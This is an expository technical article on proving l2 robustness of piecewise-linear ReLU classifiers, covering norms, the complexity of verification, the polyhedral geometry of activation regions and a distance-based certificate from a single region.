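# Certifying l2 robustness of piecewise-linear neural networks from their activation regions

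## What a robustness certificate says, and how the l2 and l-infinity norms differ

Robustness certification, a part of neural-network verification, proves that no small change to a particular input can alter the class a network assigns to it. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ so little from an ordinary one that a person would hardly notice, but that the network assigns to another class. Researchers have known since 2013 that image classifiers are vulnerable to them. Many defences looked successful when they were published because they withstood the attacks known at the time, but new attacks later defeated them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) give this history in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* as their reason for wanting a proof instead of a test.

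A classifier takes $n$ numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and computes one score per class. It assigns input $x$ to the class with the highest score, $F(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_i f_i(x)$, where $f_i(x)$ is the score of class $i$. Layers of units compute these scores from the inputs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLU units divides its input space into regions and is an affine function (linear plus a constant) on each of them, which makes exact proofs about the network possible.

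Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, write the property to prove in one line:

$$\forall x'.\quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x') = F(x).$$

The norm $\|x' - x\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form the l_p ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A classifier that satisfies the formula is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$, and any $x'$ that violates it is an adversarial example. For images, one usually also requires every pixel of $x'$ to be between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the true class, so a network that assigns the class "1" to a picture of a 7 and to every other input in the ball around it counts as locally robust there.

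Two tasks follow from the definition. The first fixes a radius and asks for a yes or a no. The second asks how far away the nearest input of another class is, a distance that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, call the pointwise robustness:

$$\rho_p(x) = \inf\{\, \|x' - x\|_p : F(x') \ne F(x) \,\}.$$

As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a solver for the yes-or-no task can also solve the distance task to any accuracy by binary search. Ten questions shrink the interval containing the distance to about a thousandth of its original length.

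### Attacks, certificates and verifiers

An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance $d$, then $\rho_p(x) \le d$. A certificate proves that the ball of some radius $r$ around $x$ contains no adversarial example, so $\rho_p(x) \ge r$, and $r is called a certified radius. A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it finds no adversarial example and a different attack still might.

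On small networks, good attacks may overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example only slightly. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks on about 2,300 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and compared the smallest l-infinity distance the attacks found for each image with the exact distance from a solver. The attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, which is accurate enough for many uses that need only an estimate. But the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, the averages leave out the 12% (MNIST) and 16% (CIFAR-10) of examples on which the solver did not reach an optimum, and an average does not guarantee the size of the error on a new image. The experiment also took about 45,000 core-hours, because measuring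 an attack's error requires computing the exact distance.

A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case correctly, with either a certificate or an adversarial example. Incomplete verifiers usually compute a set somewhat larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. When the larger set contains a wrong class, they cannot determine whether the network's actual outputs do too. A complete verifier can also leave a case undecided if it runs out of time, but Tjeng and colleagues note that it still has the advantage of settling more cases when given more time.

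The usual summary figure is verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Fromherz and colleagues proved 86 of 100 CIFAR-10 images robust for one convolutional network at l2 radius 0.1, but its VRA was 0.27 because the network misclassified 59 of those 86. VRA also depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the same comparison, three verifiers given two minutes per image produced VRAs of 0.74, 0.44 and 0 for the same small MNIST network. A low VRA can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier was too slow.

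### Measuring the change

Everything so far leaves the norm open. For a change $\delta = x' - x$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the two norms that matter most are, in the standard definitions that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

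The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, no matter how many pixels change.

In an image of four pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a change with an l2 norm of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$ and an l-infinity norm of 0.1. Brightening only one pixel by 0.2 gives the same l2 norm but twice the l-infinity norm. If the class flips when the total brightness rises by 0.4, the smallest change that flips it brightens every pixel by 0.1, so the pointwise robustness is 0.2 in l2 and 0.1 in l-infinity. If the class instead depends only on the first pixel and flips when that pixel rises by 0.2, the pointwise robustness is 0.2 in both norms. The gap between the two distances therefore depends on how many pixels affect the decision.

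The general relation is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The left inequality holds because the largest squared entry is one of the terms in the sum, and the right one holds because the sum has $n$ terms, none larger than the largest squared entry. The l2 ball of radius $r$ is round and lies inside the l-infinity ball of radius $r$, which is a box with sides of length $2r$. The two touch at the middle of each face of the box. At a corner, where every pixel has changed by $r$, the l2 distance from the centre is $r\sqrt{n}$.

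With four pixels that factor is 2. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 inputs, so the factor is 28. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 inputs and a factor of about 55. Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 does not remove the far corners, because for any $r$ up to 0.5 every pixel can move by $r$ in at least one direction.

An l-infinity certificate at radius $r$ is also an l2 certificate at radius $r$, since the l2 ball lies inside the l-infinity ball of the same radius. An l2 certificate at radius $r$ guarantees l-infinity robustness only at radius $r/\sqrt{n}$, the radius of the largest l-infinity ball that fits inside the l2 ball. Marro and Lombardi use the general rule that a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ in l_p holds in l_q at the same radius when $q < p$, and at radius $n^{1/q - 1/p}\varepsilon$ when $q > p$.

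Converting an l2 certificate to an l-infinity certificate greatly reduces the certified radius. On MNIST, an l2 radius of 0.25 becomes an l-infinity radius of about 0.009, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.1 becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.0018. This is less than half a step, so the l-infinity certificate covers no change to a stored image.

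Going the other way loses nothing in the radius, but it asks for far more than the l2 statement needs. To obtain an l2 certificate at 0.25 on MNIST from an l-infinity verifier, one has to prove the whole box of radius 0.25 free of other classes, including corners at l2 distance 7. A network can easily be robust in the round ball and fail somewhere in that box, and then the detour yields no certificate at all. (The same factor loosens verifiers that use boxes for their internal bounds.)

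### How hard exact verification is

For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed this by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is 3-SAT: given a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations, is there an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause? Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and one would imply P = NP. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A negation is $1 - x$, and a clause with entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes

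$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any entry is true and 0 if none is, at the cost of a single ReLU unit. Adding up the $y$'s gives the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. Real inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so the construction adds two more ReLU units per variable and an output constraint to force each input close to one end. A program that could always decide whether the network's output reaches the required value would then decide 3-SAT.

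*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap concerned membership in NP, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the network's input as the solution to check, but did not show that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on, and linear programming can then solve the remaining problem. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound.

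These constructions constrain inputs to a box or by other linear inequalities, which suits the l-infinity norm. An appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) also considers worst-case changes within a box. For robustness itself, Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that the l-infinity problem is coNP-complete. Proving that no adversarial example exists is the coNP counterpart of the NP problem of finding one. Wurm then extended the hardness result to every l_p norm with $p$ between 1 and infinity, including l2, by adding layers at the front of the network that map the l_p ball onto the l-infinity ball.

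His proof that the problem lies in coNP does not extend to l2, because a round ball cannot be described by a finite set of linear inequalities, and he suspects that complexity jumps sharply for norms other than l1 and l-infinity. That looks too pessimistic for l2, because once the on-off list is fixed, finding the nearest point of another class is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Marro and Lombardi avoid the difficulty by assuming inputs of fixed precision, as in any image file. They prove that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete for l-infinity and then for other l_p norms.

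Approximating the distance can also be hard. According to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the l1 distance within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln N$ of the true distance for a network of $N$ units, though the theorem covers only the l1 norm.

What the hardness results rule out is a verifier that is sound, complete and polynomial-time on every ReLU network (again, unless P = NP). Several hoped-for escapes have closed as well:

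- Low input dimension helps, but only when it is very low. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study enumeration of all the affine regions, which takes time of about $w^{(\ell-1)d}$ for $\ell$ layers of at most $w$ units and $d$ inputs. That is polynomial if depth and input dimension are fixed. They show it to be essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. For MNIST the exponent is at least 784.
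- Narrow layers are no refuge for networks applied repeatedly to their own output: *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) has NP-hardness already at a width of four units.
- Nor does noise in the weights help. One might suspect that the hard networks rest on exact coincidences among their weights, which any disturbance would destroy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds 3-SAT networks whose margin between "safe" and "unsafe" grows in proportion to the number of clauses $m$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$ on every weight then changes the right answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$, so a verifier that was fast on average over the noise would still solve 3-SAT.

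These theorems do not show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Soltanalian expressly disclaims that conclusion, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without regard to how likely training is to produce them. The theorems also do not rule out a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete. On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distance, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

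Complete verifiers can run far faster than their worst case. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, for which trying every on-off combination would mean checking $2^{300}$ cases. Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for one MNIST classifier at l-infinity radius 0.1, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and certifying the rest.

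## How a ReLU network divides its input space into regions

A ReLU unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern of a network input lists which units are on, and an activation region is the set of all inputs with the same pattern. Within a region no unit changes state, so the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, which makes it affine there.

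### The affine function on a region

Write $h^{(0)} = x$ for the input. Each of the $L$ hidden layers computes

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \max(0, z^{(l)}),$$

where the matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the layer's weights, one row per unit, and the vector $b^{(l)}$ holds its constants. The entries of $z^{(l)}$ are the pre-activations, the values that the units have before the ReLU. The output layer computes the class scores in the same way but without a ReLU.

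Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, remove the ReLUs by turning each layer of them into a matrix multiplication. For a given activation pattern, let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then $h^{(l)} = \Sigma^{(l)} z^{(l)}$ for every input with that pattern. Substituting each layer into the next gives $z^{(l)} = V^{(l)} x + a^{(l)}$, with $V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$, $a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$ and

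$$V^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)} \Sigma^{(l)} V^{(l)}, \qquad a^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)} \Sigma^{(l)} a^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}.$$

The last step of the recursion gives the scores, $f(x) = V^{(L+1)} x + a^{(L+1)}$.

The same numbers also describe the region. Unit $i$ of layer $l$ has a row $V_i^{(l)}$ and a constant $a_i^{(l)}$. Inputs in the region satisfy $V_i^{(l)} x + a_i^{(l)} \ge 0$ if the pattern has the unit on, and the opposite inequality if it has the unit off. This inequality, the unit's activation constraint, confines the region to one side of the hyperplane $V_i^{(l)} x + a_i^{(l)} = 0$, where the unit switches. In a network with $N$ hidden units, each region has $N$ such constraints and is the intersection of $N$ half-spaces. Intersections of half-spaces are convex, so every activation region is a convex polyhedron, and the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it.

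The constraints select exactly the inputs with the assumed activation pattern, even though they apply the second-layer formulas to every $x$ and those formulas are correct only for inputs with the assumed first-layer pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows this layer by layer. The first layer's pre-activations do not depend on any pattern, so the first-layer constraints select exactly the inputs with the assumed first-layer pattern. Any input for which a second-layer formula is wrong violates one of these constraints and is already excluded. The second-layer formulas are correct for the remaining inputs, so the second-layer constraints select exactly those that also have the assumed second-layer pattern. The same argument applies to each later layer.

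Conventions differ for a unit whose pre-activation is exactly zero. Fromherz and colleagues count it as on, Stargalla and colleagues as off, and Jordan and colleagues as both. The choice cannot affect the scores, because the unit outputs zero in either state. Counting it as both is convenient for geometry, since each region then includes its own boundary and neighbouring regions share their border.

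Decision boundaries come out of the same calculation. In a given region, classes $c$ and $s$ have equal scores where

$$\left(V_c^{(L+1)} - V_s^{(L+1)}\right) x + a_c^{(L+1)} - a_s^{(L+1)} = 0,$$

which is again a hyperplane. Only the part of it inside the region belongs to the network's real decision boundary, because the formula is wrong everywhere else. With $K$ classes, the inputs in the region that the network assigns to class $c$ satisfy $K - 1$ further linear inequalities, so they too form a convex polyhedron.

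### Computing the constraints from the pattern alone

Croce and colleagues note that one forward pass on a known input yields every $V$ and $a$ for the region around it, with little more computation than running the network. Obtaining them is harder in a search through neighbouring regions, because the search reaches a region by changing an entry of a pattern and may have no input from that region to run.

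Fromherz and colleagues compute the row $V_i^{(l)}$ by backpropagation, since it is the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the input. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives from the unit back to the input. Only the ReLU derivatives depend on the input, and each is 1 or 0 according to whether its unit is on. The activation pattern already contains these ones and zeros, so backpropagation can take them from there. To compute the constant $a_i^{(l)}$, they run the network forward at $x = 0$, where $V_i^{(l)} x$ is zero and only the constant remains. This pass must also take its ones and zeros from the pattern instead of applying the ReLU, since the zero input usually lies in another region. Both passes use operations that graphics processors already perform quickly for training.

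The procedure does not check that the region exists. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) proves that every assignment of "on" and "off" to the units specifies a single region, but the region may be empty because its inequalities contradict one another. One example network from Stargalla and colleagues has six hidden units and therefore 64 possible patterns, but only seven occur, partly because two first-layer units compute $x_2$ and $-x_2$, which cannot both be positive. Linear programming can determine whether a set of constraints has a solution, but it takes much more computation than the two passes.

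### A network with two units

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. Let $g$ be the score of A minus the score of B, with

$$g(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2).$$

The network assigns $x$ to class A when $g(x)$ is positive. The first unit switches between active and inactive at the line $x_1 = 0.5$, and the second at the line $x_2 = -2$. The two lines cross, so all four activation patterns occur.

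| Units on | Region | $g$ on the region | Decision boundary in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le -2$ | $3$ | none |
| first | $x_1 \ge 0.5$, $x_2 \le -2$ | $4 - 2x_1$ | $x_1 = 2$ |
| second | $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \ge -2$ | $1 - x_2$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
| both | $x_1 \ge 0.5$, $x_2 \ge -2$ | $2 - 2x_1 - x_2$ | $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ |

We can compute the last row from the activation pattern alone. Both units are on and $g$ subtracts both, so their weight rows $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give the gradient $(-2, -1)$. At the zero input, the pre-activations are $-1$ and $2$. Since both units are on in the pattern, both values pass through unchanged, and the constant is $3 - (-1) - 2 = 2$. An ordinary forward pass at the zero input would replace the $-1$ with 0 and give 1, which is the constant for the region that contains the zero input.

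Near the origin, the decision boundary follows $x_2 = 1$ for $x_1 \le 0.5$ and $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ for $x_1 \ge 0.5$, with a corner at $(0.5, 1)$. The line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ is not a decision boundary where $x_1 < 0.5$. For example, the point $(0, 2)$ lies on this line, but $g = -1$ there, so the network assigns it to B.

### Later layers cut each region separately

In the first layer, each unit's pre-activation is a single affine function of the input, so the unit switches between active and inactive at one hyperplane that runs through the whole input space. These hyperplanes form a hyperplane arrangement, which divides the space into convex regions the way straight lines divide a sheet of paper. The first-layer constraints differ between regions only in which side of each hyperplane the region lies on, so Fromherz and colleagues compute them once and reuse them for every region and every test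 image.

A second-layer unit's pre-activation is affine only within each first-layer region, so the unit can have a different hyperplane in each one. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, describe the result as a nested hyperplane arrangement. The second layer adds an arrangement inside every region of the first, the third layer adds one inside every resulting region, and so on. The paper calls a region given by an activation pattern of the first $l$ layers the parent, and calls the regions into which layer $l + 1$ divides it the children. Each child lies inside its parent, so if a parent contains no decision boundary, neither do its descendants.

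The pieces of a unit's hyperplane in adjacent regions still join up. Suppose unit $j$ of layer $l$ switches from off to on. The pre-activation of unit $i$ in the next layer then gains the term

$$W_{ij}^{(l+1)} \left( V_j^{(l)} x + a_j^{(l)} \right).$$

The expression in brackets is zero on the hyperplane where unit $j$ switches, so the old and new formulas agree there but differ elsewhere. The hyperplane of unit $i$ therefore generally changes direction where it crosses that of unit $j$. The decision boundary of the two-unit network bends in the same way at $x_1 = 0.5$, where crossing subtracts $2x_1 - 1$ from $g$ and turns $1 - x_2$ into $2 - 2x_1 - x_2$.

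Hanin and Rolnick (2019) state in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, except for a set of weights with measure zero, the set where a unit switches coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the layers before it. It can bend only where it meets the switching set of an earlier unit. Such a set is usually called a bent hyperplane, but Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that it can cross itself or fall into disconnected parts. In their two-dimensional example, three first-layer units cut the plane into seven regions. The bent hyperplane of one second-layer unit forms a ring through six of them, cutting each in two and leaving the middle region whole, for a total of 13 regions.

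A unit may also fail to cut a region, either because its hyperplane there lies outside the region or because its pre-activation is constant and it has no hyperplane. The second case arises whenever all the units that feed into it are off, which leaves its pre-activation equal to its bias. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) builds the regions layer by layer and cuts each region only with units whose pre-activation varies over it. A program that computes constraints must also handle constant pre-activations, since the constraint's coefficients are then all zero and the inequality holds either everywhere or nowhere.

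### How the regions fit together

A search that moves from region to region must determine what lies on the other side of each surface. This is easier because the regions form a polyhedral complex, a collection of polyhedra in which any two that touch meet in a whole face of each. A face is the part of a polyhedron where one or more of its constraints hold with equality, such as a facet, an edge or a corner. Square tiles laid in a grid form a polyhedral complex, but bricks in an ordinary wall do not, because the rows are offset and each brick shares only half of its top side with each brick above it.

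Jordan and colleagues prove the property by adding the units one at a time. The first unit cuts the input space into two half-spaces, which meet in the hyperplane between them. Now suppose that the regions so far form a complex and that $P$ and $Q$ are two of them, with a common face. The next unit may cut $P$ and $Q$ along different hyperplanes, because it may have a different formula on each. But its pre-activation is continuous and has just one value at each point of the common face, so both cuts meet that face in the same place. The pieces therefore still match up, and repeating the step for every unit in every layer gives the full set of regions. (The proof leaves out regions so flat that they have no interior.)

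Certification also restricts the inputs in two ways. Limiting pixels to values between 0 and 1 cuts every region with the same hyperplanes. Keeping only the inputs with the same class as $x$ cuts each region where two class scores are equal, and because the scores are continuous, the argument for units also applies to these cuts. After both restrictions, the regions still form a polyhedral complex, though their union need not be convex.

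Jordan and colleagues show that if polyhedra form a complex, the surface of their union consists of some of their own facets, so it has at most as many pieces as the polyhedra have constraints in total. Otherwise, the surface can be far more complicated. They construct $k$ polyhedra in $n$ dimensions, each with only two constraints, whose union has a surface of at least about $k^{n-1}$ convex pieces. At the input dimension of an image classifier, that would be too many to list.

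Neighbouring regions share a facet and normally differ in the state of one unit. They lie on opposite sides of the facet's hyperplane, and every unit whose boundary is that hyperplane changes state between them. Two units could both change only if their hyperplanes coincided, which Jordan and colleagues rule out for weights in general position. Flipping one entry of the activation pattern therefore gives the pattern of the region across the facet. Lim and colleagues build a graph with a node for each pattern and an edge between any two that differ in one unit, and a search can follow its edges.

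Hand-made weights can break the rule that neighboring regions differ in the state of only one unit. In the six-unit network of Stargalla and colleagues, crossing the line $x_2 = 0$ at a point where $x_1$ is negative changes the state of five units at once. Flipping only one of the five gives a pattern whose region is either empty or has no interior, so a program that flips one unit at a time and discards such regions would never cross the line there. Training with ordinary floating-point weights is unlikely to produce such exact coincidences. They may be more likely when weights are rounded to a few bits or copied from one unit to another.

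According to *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020), every ReLU network is affine on the cells of a certain polyhedral complex. For almost all weights, the full-dimensional cells are the activation regions together with their borders. The exceptions include networks with a second-layer unit that adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with positive weights and no bias. The unit's pre-activation is zero throughout the quadrant where both inputs are negative, so the set where it "switches" is a quarter of the plane instead of a line.

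A region has one constraint per hidden unit, but many may be redundant, meaning that the other constraints already imply them. Only the non-redundant constraints produce facets. Gaines and Bi prove that in a fully connected network with $d$ inputs, the average number of facets per region is at most $2d$, whatever the width and depth, for almost all weights. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, this bound is 1,568, so in a network with 10,000 hidden units at least 84% of a region's constraints are redundant on average. This average weights all regions equally, but certification starts from regions that contain data, and those tended to have more neighbours in Gaines and Bi's experiments. Every region has at least as many facets as there are inputs or first-layer units, whichever is smaller.

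Croce and colleagues find that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for a single region to give a useful certificate. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) shows pairs of images that look quite different yet lie in the same region. Both findings can hold because, with hundreds of input dimensions, a region can extend a long way in some directions while one of its facets passes very close to the image. The distance to that facet limits the radius that the region can certify.

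### Activation regions and linear regions

Many papers use the term "linear regions", often without specifying whether it means the sets of inputs with one activation pattern or the sets on which the network computes one affine function. Croce and colleagues use it for polyhedra that they construct from the activation pattern, so their linear regions are activation regions. Under the second definition, linear regions can differ from activation regions, because two neighbouring activation patterns may give the same affine function.

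Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a region in use, no two of them equivalent, and give a six-unit network whose region count depends on the definition. The network computes $\max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1))$. It has seven activation regions, of which two are rays with no area and five have an interior. The output is $-x_2$ on three of those five, so the five regions have only three different affine functions between them. The three regions with output $-x_2$ form a connected set that is not convex, because it contains $(-4, -1)$ and $(4, 3)$ but not their midpoint $(0, 1)$, where the output is 0 instead of $-1$. Covering the plane with convex pieces on which the function is affine takes at least four pieces. Mixing up the definitions has caused small errors in published work, including an algorithm that does not produce the kind of region its author said it finds.

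It is less clear than some papers suggest how often activation regions and linear regions differ in practice. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that regions whose activation patterns differ in one unit have different slopes, and describes this as true for all weights outside a set of measure zero. That is false for some deep networks, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1)$. Its first unit switches at $x = 0$, but the second unit is off on both sides, so the slope is zero on both. This remains true under small changes to the weights, so the exceptions fill a set of positive measure. Hanin and Rolnick claim only that, for generic weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions. They note that many activation regions can merge when, for example, an entire layer is off.

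Activation regions are safer to use for certification because they are convex, their constraints follow directly from the weights, and the affine formula is exact on each of them. Processing two regions separately when they share the same affine function takes some extra time but cannot make a certificate wrong.

### Convolutions, pooling and other layers

The derivation used fully connected layers with ReLUs, but it works for any layers that are affine once the activation pattern is fixed. A convolution is a weight matrix in which many entries are zero and many others are equal. Average pooling is a fixed weighted sum, and batch normalisation is also affine in a trained network, where its scaling factors no longer change. Lim and colleagues note that all three can be expressed with suitable weights and constants. They add that a softmax after the output layer, which turns scores into probabilities,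 doesn't move the decision boundaries because it keeps the order of the scores.

Skip connections add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. To handle them, Joyce and Verschelde replace the previous layer's output in the recursion with the sum of all the outputs that the current layer receives. A sum of affine functions is affine, so the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with zero. The diagonal matrix then has $\alpha$ where it had 0, and each unit still switches where its pre-activation is zero. A leaky unit can also be written with ordinary ReLUs, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are convex for every piecewise-linear activation function. Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no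 such regions, so verifying them requires other methods.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values, so the activation pattern must also record which value is the largest. For a pool of $k$ values, this adds $k - 1$ linear constraints, each requiring the largest value to be at least as large as one of the others. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, include max-pooling, convolutional and residual networks among the piecewise-affine classifiers but warn that they "require special care", and restrict their own derivation to fully connected networks. One difficulty is that if the pool follows a ReLU layer and all the units feeding it are off, its inputs tie at zero throughout a region, so several patterns describe the same network inputs. Applying the pool before the ReLU gives the same output and avoids these ties.

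Jordan and colleagues state that their results, including the polyhedral complex, hold for convolutional and skip layers and for both kinds of pooling. Results for "almost all weights" do not automatically transfer to convolutional layers. A convolution forces many weights to be equal, and the settings that satisfy those equalities have measure zero among all weight settings of a fully connected layer. A theorem that excludes a set of measure zero could therefore, in principle, exclude every convolutional network. This is unlikely to be a problem in the first layer, because copies of a filter at different positions read different pixels and so switch at different hyperplanes. Deeper layers require either a separate proof that neighbouring regions differ in one unit or a search that still works when several units switch together.

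## The certificate from a single region, and training that enlarges it

A ball around an input contains no adversarial example if it stays inside the input's activation region and does not reach a decision boundary there. Finding the largest such ball requires only the distances from the input to a list of hyperplanes, and a short formula gives each distance.

### The distance from a point to a hyperplane

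Let $H$ be the hyperplane of all points $z$ with $w \cdot z + b = 0$. The l_p distance from an input $x$ to $H$ is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the l_p norm. The l2 norm is its own dual. The l-infinity norm and the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, are duals of each other.

Croce and colleagues derive the formula from Hölder's inequality, according to which $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$ for any two vectors. A change $\delta$ that moves $x$ onto $H$ must satisfy $w \cdot (x + \delta) + b = 0$, so $w \cdot \delta = -(w \cdot x + b)$. Hölder's inequality then gives

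$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q},$$

and no shorter change can reach $H$. (The printed proof has $\|w\|_p$ in these last steps, where it should have the dual norm.) A change of exactly this length also exists. For l2 it is a step straight along $w$. For l-infinity it moves every coordinate that has a non-zero weight by the same amount, $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_1$, each in the direction that brings the point closer to $H$.

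In the four-pixel example from the first section, the class flips when total brightness rises by 0.4, so $w = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $|w \cdot x + b| = 0.4$. The l2 norm of $w$ is 2 and its l1 norm is 4, which gives the same distances as before, 0.2 in l2 and 0.1 in l-infinity.

### Two distances and a theorem

The activation constraint of unit $i$ in layer $l$ has the hyperplane $V_i^{(l)} z + a_i^{(l)} = 0$. At $x$ itself, the left-hand side is simply the unit's pre-activation $z_i^{(l)}(x)$, which the forward pass has already computed. The distance from $x$ to the nearest of these hyperplanes is

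$$d_B(x) = \min_{l,\,i} \frac{|z_i^{(l)}(x)|}{\|V_i^{(l)}\|_q}.$$

If the network assigns $x$ to class $c$, the distance to the nearest decision boundary of the local affine function is

$$d_D(x) = \min_{s \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|V_c^{(L+1)} - V_s^{(L+1)}\|_q}.$$

Terms with a zero denominator have no hyperplane, and the minimum leaves them out.

Croce and colleagues prove that the smaller of $d_B$ and $d_D$ is a certified radius, and that $d_D$ equals the pointwise robustness if $d_D \le d_B$.

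To prove the lower bound, take any input closer to $x$ than both distances. The line segment from $x$ to this input crosses no activation hyperplane, so it stays in the region of $x$, where the affine formulas are exact. The segment also crosses no decision hyperplane of those formulas, so class $c$ still has the highest score at that input.

To prove exactness, suppose $d_D \le d_B$, and let $z$ be the point closest to $x$ on the nearest decision hyperplane. Since $z$ is at most $d_B$ from $x$, it lies in the region or on its boundary, where the affine formula is correct. Class $c$ therefore ties with another class at $z$, and the lower bound rules out any closer tie. Croce and colleagues count a tie as a change of class. If the other class must win outright, the proof requires $d_D < d_B$, so that a small step past $z$ stays inside the region.

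The certificate remains valid when distances are measured to whole hyperplanes instead of to the region's facets. The point of a hyperplane closest to $x$ may lie far outside the region, and most activation constraints are redundant and produce no facet. But a hyperplane is never farther from $x$ than any piece of it, so using the whole hyperplane can shrink the certificate but never enlarge it. For $d_B$, the result is exact. The line from $x$ to the closest point on the closest hyperplane meets no other hyperplane first, so that point lies on the region's surface. $d_B$ is therefore the distance to the edge of the region, and there is no need to remove the redundant constraints with linear programming.

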